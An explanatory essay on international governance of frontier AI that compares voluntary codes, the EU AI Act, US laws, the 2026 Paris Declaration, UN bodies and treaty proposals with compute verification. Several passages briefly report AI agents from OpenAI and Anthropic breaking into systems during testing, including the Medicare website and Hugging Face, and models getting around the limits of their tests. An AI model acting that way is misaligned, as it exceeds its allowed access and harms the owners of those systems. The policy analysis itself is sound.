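The G7, a group of rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI process in 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers that October. A company that follows the code tests its models for dangerous abilities, publishes their limitations, protects the weights from theft and shares information about incidents. In 2025 the OECD began publishing companies' own accounts of how they apply the code, and 20 organisations took part in the first round. The OECD does not audit these accounts, so a company can get credit for an inaccurate one.

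ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, still considers the process a common foundation for AI governance. TV BUS's opinion piece *¡El G7 no debe acelerar sino asegurar la IA!* argues that the process soon lost momentum and that the G7's digital ministers had little to show in 2026 beyond a few more corporate signatures. The critic is closer to the truth about what companies must do, because the code is still voluntary, as it was in 2023. But companies' published answers to the same questions at least let outsiders compare them.

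The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Chinese developers such as Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. That is a stronger promise than any in the Paris text, although each company sets its own limit and decides whether it has reached it.

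Companies kept these commitments only in part. Of the 20 companies that had promised to publish a framework, 12 had done so by the end of 2025, according to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. xAI published a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version and finished it in August. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. SaferAI chose the criteria itself, and standards from industries such as nuclear power may be too demanding for one as young as AI.

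In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, several weeks before publishing the first safety documentation for it. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The commitments probably did encourage some companies to write or publish policies that they otherwise would not have, and legislators later made similar policies compulsory.

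### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act is a law, so it applies to companies whether or not they agree to it. Since August 2025, anyone who places a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

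Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Its developer must then test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. For example, companies that follow it have five days to make a first report after learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the act applies to all of them.

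The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other arrangement in this section gives an outside body comparable powers over a frontier developer.

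The act applies to foreign firms because it depends on where a company offers its model, not where it is based. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. As with X in Brazil, a company that wants customers there has to accept the rules. This works less well if a developer keeps a model out of Europe. For example, European governments mainly wanted access to Mythos Preview, and a power to order its withdrawal would not have given them that.

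Internal models are a larger gap because the act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. The Commission expects developers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, so it could argue that the act covers some of these failures once the company sells the model in Europe. But it would have a much easier case if Europeans were already using the model.

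### What the United States requires

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. California defines reportable incidents narrowly, and its definition would probably not cover an agent that opened some files if no one was killed or injured.

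The federal government relies mainly on companies' cooperation. Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary process, which Biometric Update contrasts with the binding duties in California and the EU. Companies can decline to take part without breaking federal law. However, the government can also use export controls, as it did against Fable 5 in June 2026 without needing Anthropic's agreement. These controls give the government much more power than the voluntary process does, but they also give companies more to object to.

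On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although NDTV Profit quotes Trump as calling it "morally binding". The Brussels Times describes it as mainly self-regulation.

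The auditor is the most promising part of the accord. Financial auditors have caught frauds but also missed many, partly because the companies they audit pay them. An auditor of AI companies would be a much better check if it could see internal models and publish a critical finding without the company's permission. Even then, customers, investors or a government would have to act on the finding, because the accord has no penalty of its own.

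### What companies promised in Paris

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The Élysée published the text they produced that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Sources disagree about who signed. Government.nl lists nine national leaders and nine companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which relies on the Canadian prime minister's office, lists six leaders, ten companies and four civil-society groups. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, also counts six countries and ten companies. The six countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the tenth company is Sakana AI of Japan.

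The Dutch government's list of signatories also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. According to ASCII, Japan declined to join, and its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the government should not prejudge any particular approach. The UK Government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes the prime minister's part in the meeting but does not mention a signature. The newspaper ABC Color reports that the leaders of all three countries attended, so the Dutch government may have listed participants as signatories, and six leaders and ten companies is the safer count.

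The shutdown commitment is the firmest. Developers promise to build ways to restrict, pause or shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This would cover an agent like the one that entered the Medicare website, while the EU's law might not. The promise applies only to operations "within their control", so it excludes copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. It also doesn't specify when a developer must restrict, pause or shut down a model. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its Medicare agent at any time, but it did not know it had a reason to.

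Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The promise has no qualifying phrase, though the text doesn't specify whether they must tell the public or only a regulator, or how soon. Limiting disclosure to known risks is reasonable, since nobody can disclose a risk they haven't found, but it gives companies a reason not to look hard for risks.

Developers will support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". These qualifications weaken the promise so much that a company that already gives access to a few testers of its choice could fairly claim to comply without changing anything. In a separate, stronger passage, the signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities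 have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. How much this requires depends on the authorities, and in a country with no such standards it requires almost nothing.

The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This could help outsiders judge which of two models is more dangerous, which is hard now because each company chooses its own tests and reports them in its own way. But someone still has to decide which results are too sensitive to publish, and those are most likely to be the most alarming ones.

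The declaration's commitments on incident reporting are weaker than summaries of it suggest. The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning, but on particular incidents they only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They want "timely" information but don't define the word. OpenAI emailed Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it. Most people would not call that timely, but OpenAI could argue that it was, and the text gives no official the job of judging.

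The six governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and they recognise the need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. If they passed such laws, someone injured abroad might have a clearer claim than Australia had. The companies acknowledge the danger of people removing the protections from open-weight models but make no specific promise about it.

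### Does the declaration have teeth?

CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, complained that the Paris text "lacks teeth", and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. In September 2025, CeSIA helped launch an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on verifiable "red lines" for AI, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without human control (described in Génération-NT's *IA hors de contrôle*). Macron's signatories did not agree on any red lines, with seven weeks left before that deadline.

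The criticism is fair. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, and the declaration itself has none either. A signatory could do nothing for two years without clearly missing a deadline. The best defence of the declaration is that governments often start with a vague text and add detail later. A shared format for test results could become a legal requirement, much as the Seoul frameworks did. But the drafters could have set a date for the repository without deterring anyone from signing.

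The more serious weakness is that the United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* doubts that the commitments can be effective without broader support, especially from the two countries leading the field. Google, Meta and xAI had all signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they do not object to signing agreements in general. They may care more about a request from their own president. New signatories can still join the declaration.

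10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plans for a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He wants developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risks. For now he has only asked companies to be transparent, though Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that developers also face the threat of legislation.

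According to ABC Color, the French presidency presents the declaration as the first to unite AI companies' commitments behind a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. This is not literally true, because companies made such commitments in Seoul in 2024, and the Paris text credits them as groundwork. Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* traces large AI firms' promises to let safety institutes test their systems to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Before that, companies and governments had also backed joint texts on cybersecurity and terrorist videos.

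The Paris Declaration may be the first text on frontier AI that several heads of government and company chiefs have signed together. In Seoul, governments and companies endorsed separate documents, and the agreement on testing at Bletchley was a summary by the chair. This change in diplomatic form makes a company's promise more visible, but the promise is no more binding than one the company made alone.

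Macron described a stricter arrangement in an interview about a separate charter on children and AI. According to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), he said companies would accept the principle of outside audit and certification before children use their models. If developers can accept that for a chatbot, they would find it harder to argue that a model that can break into a hospital's network cannot be certified.

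The table compares the arrangements on the four questions.

| Arrangement | Who signed, or whom it covers | What a company has to do | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (2023) | G7 governments adopted it, and companies may join | Test models, manage risks and publish limitations | Nobody, though the OECD publishes companies' own reports | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies | Publish a framework, and stop if risks exceed the company's own limits | The company | Bad publicity |
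| EU AI Act | Any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market | Document models; for the riskiest, also test them, reduce risks and report serious incidents | European Commission | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover, or withdrawal of the model |
| California and New York laws | Large frontier developers | Publish frameworks and report certain incidents | State officials | Financial penalties |
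| Executive Order 14409 | Companies that choose to take part | Cooperate with a voluntary federal process | Federal officials | No penalty for staying out |
| White House Accord (2026) | President Trump and six companies | Set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | The auditor and the company's board | No legal penalty |
| Paris Declaration on AI (2026) | Probably six leaders and ten companies | Be able to shut models down, disclose known risks and support some outside testing | National authorities, where they have standards | No penalty in the text |

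### What can the United Nations do?

The UN has brought many countries into the discussion of AI governance, but it has placed no duties on AI companies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which deal only with non-military AI.

The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They assess the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause, and report every year without telling governments which policies to adopt. They can speak plainly about a company. For example, Biometric Update quotes the panel as calling the intrusion at Hugging Face "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI. But the panel cannot make OpenAI hand over its logs, so for such incidents it depends on what companies and their investigators choose to publish.

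The Global Dialogue is a meeting where governments, companies and other groups exchange views, but it cannot make rules. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first one in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in May 2027. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both bodies, expects no chance to give them more power until a review in 2027 or 2028 (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

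Oweke also complains that AI companies call for governments to act together but have not participated meaningfully when the UN discusses the subject. That may be a little harsh, since people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies sit on a commission that the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September. But appearing before the council requires very little of a company and gives the council no power over it.

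The Security Council could go beyond discussing AI and impose duties on every UN member, as it did in its 2004 resolution on weapons of mass destruction and non-state actors. Governments would then have to apply those duties to their companies. But the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, could each veto such a resolution. The day before the council met, Trump had told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, whom Goldberg interviewed, thinks the council has followed the rest of the UN, which began discussing AI in 2013 with autonomous weapons.

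At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged governments to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks by next year, with independent and credible oversight, The Brussels Times reports. A secretary-general cannot create such a framework, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to take up the proposal.

The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, mainly to build support for the May dialogue. Informal meetings do not normally adopt resolutions, so this one is unlikely to create new duties for AI companies. But at a formal meeting, any member can propose a resolution to open treaty negotiations, and no country can veto it.

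## Could states control AI companies through a treaty?

States could probably control the largest frontier developers through a treaty if the United States, China and the main chip-making countries all wanted one. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that governments could find and inspect the data centers where it happens. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capabilities with less compute, so the treaty would have to become stricter every year to keep controlling those capabilities.

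### Certifying countries rather than companies

Under jurisdictional certification, an international body checks how well each country regulates its AI companies, and the companies deal only with their own governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization to do this. Its members would refuse to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

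According to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack), a few major countries could start the scheme, and others would then have a commercial reason to join. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic and a strong version. In the basic version, each member decides whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its law to get a certificate.

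Governments usually leave it to one another to enforce shared rules. Harack argues that the strong version reverses this, because the restrictions would apply automatically and governments would have to act together to avoid them. That seems optimistic, because a single parliament can suspend its own law, and its country would risk losing its certificate only if the other members were willing to withdraw it.

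Several existing bodies already judge countries in this way. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), they monitor whether countries adopt good rules and in some cases whether they enforce them:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines, but it leaves penalties to other governments. In 2021 US officials decided that Mexico's oversight fell short of the organisation's standards, and Mexican airlines could not add new US routes until 2023.
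- The International Maritime Organization also audits countries, but shipowners can register ships in countries where they do little business, such as Liberia. Ports therefore inspect foreign ships themselves and detain unsafe ones.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 without a treaty, lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. A country on its "grey list" has agreed to fix its problems by a deadline, and FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks there. It is tougher on Iran, which let its action plan expire in 2018. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* describes how it asked all countries in 2019 to supervise the branches of Iranian banks more closely and require more reporting of transactions.

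Two economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that even being on the grey list reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. AI certification would not need a treaty either, which Harack counts as an advantage.

These bodies have the most influence over countries that need other countries' business. Mexico's airlines needed access to American airports, but the United States does not need foreign permission to buy Nvidia's chips. In 2016, FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but it never put the country on the grey list. One such rating would not have put any country on the list, but it is hard to imagine FATF's members treating the United States as they treat Iran.

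The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can recognise a chip but can't tell whether an engineer designed a car part with help from an uncertified model. In 1993, members of the Montreal Protocol considered a similar ban on products made with ozone-destroying chemicals but not containing them, and decided that it was not feasible. Banning sales of the model itself would be easier, since a developer needs customers and a way to collect their money.

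The certifier would also need to know much more than a country's laws. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries on their AI rules, relies on public searches to judge whether they can cooperate and enforce rules across borders. One of its indicators is whether the national accreditation body has joined an arrangement for recognising foreign certificates. Such searches are a reasonable way to compare 20 or 30 countries cheaply, but they would not show whether a regulator had ever refused a powerful company anything. A certifier would have to visit the regulator, read its files and perhaps repeat some of its tests.

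### Making chip imports conditional

Belfield's design would use access to chips to enforce certification. Each country would regulate training runs above a compute threshold, usually 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An International AI Agency would align the national rules and monitor compliance. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that failed to comply. His model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that have not accepted IAEA safeguards. Belfield also proposes a joint AI project between the United States, its allies and companies.

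Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres directly, while Trager's organisation would certify governments. Belfield regards this as a difference of degree. His controls would also be narrow, covering less than 1 percent of high-end chips, or roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. He thinks only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part, because they control the chip supply.

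He expected China to stay out, at least initially, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American export controls and Western fears of espionage. That would leave Chinese frontier developers outside the agreement, and China has its own chip industry. Belfield replies that American controls already deny China advanced chips, while his agreement would give it a way to earn them. Like critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Gulf states that buy many chips could also complain about a club that decides who may have a powerful technology.

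Belfield expected governments to build on rules like the US executive order that, in 2024, required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, leaving governments with less to build on.

### One company, from plan to release

Suppose that both designs exist, and that Tern, an imaginary Canadian company, wants to train a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

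1. The international body has already examined Canada's law, its regulator's staff and its record of enforcement, and has certified the country.
2. Tern sends its training plan to the Canadian regulator with a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Independent assessors comment on it. The regulator approves the plan, rejects it or asks for changes.
3. Tern orders 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100. The US government allows the export because Canada has a certificate, and the seller records each chip's serial number, owner and location in an international register.
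4. Tern trains the model for about 70 days, with the chips running at half their top speed. The data centre reports how heavily it uses them, and auditors compare these reports with the approved plan. Government testers examine the model partway through.
5. The testers examine the finished model. The regulator authorises its release, or tells Tern to do more tests or add model protections.
6. Tern sells the model in Germany, which accepts it because Canada is certified. German officials do not have to repeat every test.

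If the Canadian regulator let Tern release the model after it failed its tests, the international body could not fine Tern. It could warn Canada, set a deadline and eventually withdraw the certificate, after which no Canadian developer could import advanced chips. Tern's Canadian rivals would therefore have reason to want a strict regulator. But the penalty would also harm companies that had done nothing wrong, so members might hesitate to use it. A list like FATF's grey list would be a useful intermediate step.

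The sequence also does not cover the period between training and release, when a company uses a model internally. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during that period. The regulator would therefore have to approve what Tern's agents can do on the internet before release, which Belfield's phases do not specify.

### A treaty to stop

Some researchers want a treaty that would rule out Tern's plan entirely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that AI much smarter than people at every mental task would cause human extinction, so their treaty would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. They concede that governments are not willing to do this today and suggest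 building up to it in stages.

Their draft sorts training runs by compute:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, all training is banned.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a company needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and can use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a company can train freely.
- For models that existed before the treaty, further training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is banned.

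Tern's run would use 300 times the limit. Even GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by Belfield's figure, would have used 20 times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The draft gives the United States and China most of the power. They would be the first members of an executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could admit other members, but a country outside it would have to follow rules it could not vote on. The draft's justification is that these two countries lead in AI and that a small council can act quickly.

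Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to list these chips, with serial numbers where available, and would then update the list at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and permission. Companies could keep ownership of their data centres. Countries outside the treaty would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

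National agencies would punish companies and researchers who broke the rules. Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke them, or against a non-member that was building superintelligence. They could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project, a phrase broad enough to include a cyberattack or an air strike. An attack could also end inspections, as the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites did.

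### What did the leaders call for in September 2026?

WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a much milder text at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September 2026. That text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), warns that capable systems have recently got around the limits of their tests and exploited vulnerabilities. It calls for companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents.

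Støre compared the institution he envisions to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes the Call's more cautious text, which urges UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding and does not define those thresholds.

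Hindustan Times counts 22 endorsers of the Call, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. Of the five places that Belfield considers essential for controlling chips, only the Netherlands appears in Asianet Newsable's list of endorsing countries. Its endorsement is useful because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Call does not commit the Dutch government to using that leverage.

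A threshold based on capability would measure the right thing, but testers can confirm a dangerous capability only once the model exists. By then, somebody may have stolen or published the model. Most treaty proposals therefore base the threshold on compute, which a government can estimate before training starts.

### How could inspectors check?

Belfield thinks a chip register could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each time a chip changed hands, the new holder would become responsible for it, and auditors would check a random sample. Chip production is also easy to monitor. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and that two or three companies dominate the specialized memory those chips need.

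Chips that companies have already bought are harder to track. Belfield's agreement relies mainly on these chips becoming obsolete. Scher and colleagues insist on finding them because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Belfield is probably right if the aim is to watch the leading developers, but a ban on anything above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to cover old chips as well.

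Larger data centres are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, because of their size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. This is a serious weakness in their plan because, by their estimate of chip speeds, 1,000 hidden H100s could perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a year, more than it took to train GPT-4. A hundred could perform 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, three times the plan's limit. For sites that small, they rely on sales records, whistleblowers, police work and short-notice inspections.

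Inspectors would also have to check what declared chips are doing. A training run's compute is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by their top speed, the share of that speed they actually reach, and the time. For Tern:

100,000 chips × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.5 × 6.07 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

The weak point is the 0.5, the fraction of their top speed that the chips reached. If Tern claimed that its chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed when they really ran at 50 percent, it could hide 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, enough to train three models the size of GPT-4. Inspectors at plutonium plants face the same kind of problem.

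They would therefore combine several checks. They could measure power, heat and network traffic, install cameras, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. They could also limit the cables between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than answering users' questions does. Belfield describes a less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips. A chip that is secretly busy would answer late, and the auditor would learn nothing about the content of its work.

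A similar challenge could show where a chip is. The farther away the chip is, the longer its response takes, and a smuggler cannot make the signal travel faster than light. If a chip is in China instead of Europe, light needs about 40 milliseconds to travel the extra 6,000 km and back. Belfield puts this extra delay at a few microseconds, so the check would be easier than he suggests.

Remote checks are not yet secure enough to rely on. Scher and colleagues think owners could evade them by exploiting flaws in current chips. They cite a 2024 estimate that robust mechanisms inside the chips would take two to five years to develop, and by late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Until such mechanisms exist, inspectors would have to be on site. The United States already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, so this would be feasible for a few dozen huge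 data centres, but much harder for thousands of small ones.

Most of these judgements come from researchers who want such a treaty, and no government has tried the full system. Scher and colleagues themselves say that research on AI verification is at an early stage. A few friendly governments could start testing the system fairly cheaply by inspecting one another's data centres.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

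Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability to a third each year. If a capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will take 10<sup>26</sup> / *r*<sup>*t*</sup> FLOP after *t* years. The table shows the results for *r* = 3 and *r* = 6. The sixfold rate is an assumption, included to show the effect of faster progress.

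| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after 1 year | Needed after 3 years | Time until 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is enough | Time until 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then in three years a developer could use 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to reach a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. A regulator who still used the old limit would not hear about it. To keep monitoring that capability, the regulator would have to lower the limit 27-fold, and it would then cover training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

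The last column matters most for a permanent ban. Sixteen H100s can perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week, and Scher and colleagues would leave runs of that size unregulated. If the trend continued, which is far from certain, half a million dollars' worth of 2025 chips could within a decade reproduce the capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

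Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it always covers only a few leading systems, while Scher and colleagues expect that it may have to fall. They disagree because they have different goals. A rising threshold keeps governments informed about the most capable models, but it lets other developers reach, unnoticed, capabilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier. A falling threshold covers those developers too, but it eventually requires governments to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

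They propose slowing the trend itself. Their treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, lets developers spread training over many sites or improves AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where some of them work and protect whistleblowers. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier work, so monitoring them might be possible. But the treaty would severely restrict science, and someone would have to decide which mathematics is too dangerous to publish. For a regime meant only to monitor frontier developers, it would be better to review the threshold every year and test any model that performs unusually well for its size.

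### Secrecy, national champions and relocation

Companies will object that inspectors could leak their methods, a risk that varies a great deal between the proposals. Under certification, foreign auditors would mainly examine the regulator. Belfield would let inspectors check randomly chosen chips for tampering, without seeing what the chips had computed. The halt treaty is far more intrusive, because inspectors would review all the code and data for a monitored run, and the technical body could demand a copy of the model. The draft treaty forbids inspectors to take data away, and the approved methods would presumably be fairly well known already, but a company would still have good reason to worry about the security of the copy it handed over.

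Trager and colleagues exclude military and intelligence systems from their proposed agreement because they think these need separate rules. That makes an agreement easier to reach, but a government could escape it by moving a developer's riskiest work into a military programme. Outsiders might not know which rules applied there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence because many relevant documents are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. Scher and colleagues would include military data centres but let the most sensitive ones rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign visitors.

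A home state may also protect its national champion. Its regulator could approve weak safety cases, warn the company before an audit or never look for violations. The proposed remedy is to audit the regulator and penalize the whole country for its failures. That could work for Canada or the United Arab Emirates, which import their advanced chips. It would work much less well for the United States, because members that cut off trade with it would lose access to the best models and most of the chips. A treaty is therefore unlikely to restrain American developers against Washington's wishes. It would be more useful for assuring Washington that foreign developers faced similar limits, which might make American limits easier to accept.

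The last worry is that Tern could move to a country with no rules. Belfield calls such places "compute havens", by analogy with tax havens, and argues that treaty members would have no reason to sell them chips. Withholding chips would hinder a company that needs a new data centre, since it could move its head office in a month but could not export 100,000 chips without a licence. It would do less to stop a company that only wants to run a finished model, which could carry the weights on a disk.

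Members could agree to require export licences for weights as well as chips. Tern would then break Canadian law if it moved its model to a haven, although Canada might find out only after the model had left. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a similar US rule from January 2025, which put unpublished weights under export control if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but its 2026 order against Anthropic showed that it could still restrict a particular model.

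## Should companies be parties, or should frontier AI be publicly controlled?

Companies should probably sign binding safety commitments, but there is little reason to give them a vote on the rules. Public control would give people more say over frontier AI, but a government that owned the only frontier developer could become very hard to remove from power. A project shared by several governments would be safer in principle, although the most detailed plans leave most of the power with the United States.

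### Technoprudentialism

Bremmer and Suleyman's call for companies to sign agreements alongside states is part of a wider plan, which they call "technoprudentialism" in *The AI power paradox*. The name comes from macroprudential policy, in which financial authorities look for risks to the whole system instead of checking one bank at a time. The plan has five principles:

- **Precautionary:** Governments act before harm happens, and developers have to show that their systems are reasonably safe.
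- **Agile:** The rules change as the technology does.
- **Inclusive:** Companies take part in summits and sign agreements, and scientists, trade unions and others also have a say.
- **Impermeable:** The rules cover every country and every stage of the supply chain, because one careless country or company could let a dangerous model out.
- **Targeted:** Different risks get different treatment, from voluntary guidance to strict enforcement.

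Two of these principles pull against each other. Rules that cover every country usually need many governments' consent, which makes them slow to change.

Bremmer and Suleyman also propose three institutions. The first is a scientific body like the UN's climate panel, and the UN's scientific panel on AI now does much of that job. The second is an arrangement between the United States and China to slow the spread of dangerous systems, with a third party checking chips and data centres. The third is a Geotechnology Stability Board, which would respond to crises and deal directly with the largest companies.

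The model for the proposed AI board is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. But that board's members are public bodies such as central banks, finance ministries and regulators, and no commercial bank has a seat. It publishes a list of banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. An AI board could similarly list the developers whose mistakes could harm other countries, and their home states could apply stricter rules to them. That is a good idea, but it supports supervising companies rather than giving them seats on the board.

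Bremmer and Suleyman would not give companies the same rights as states, and governments would decide some matters alone and keep a final veto. But Bremmer and Suleyman do not explain how anyone would make a company keep an agreement it had signed.

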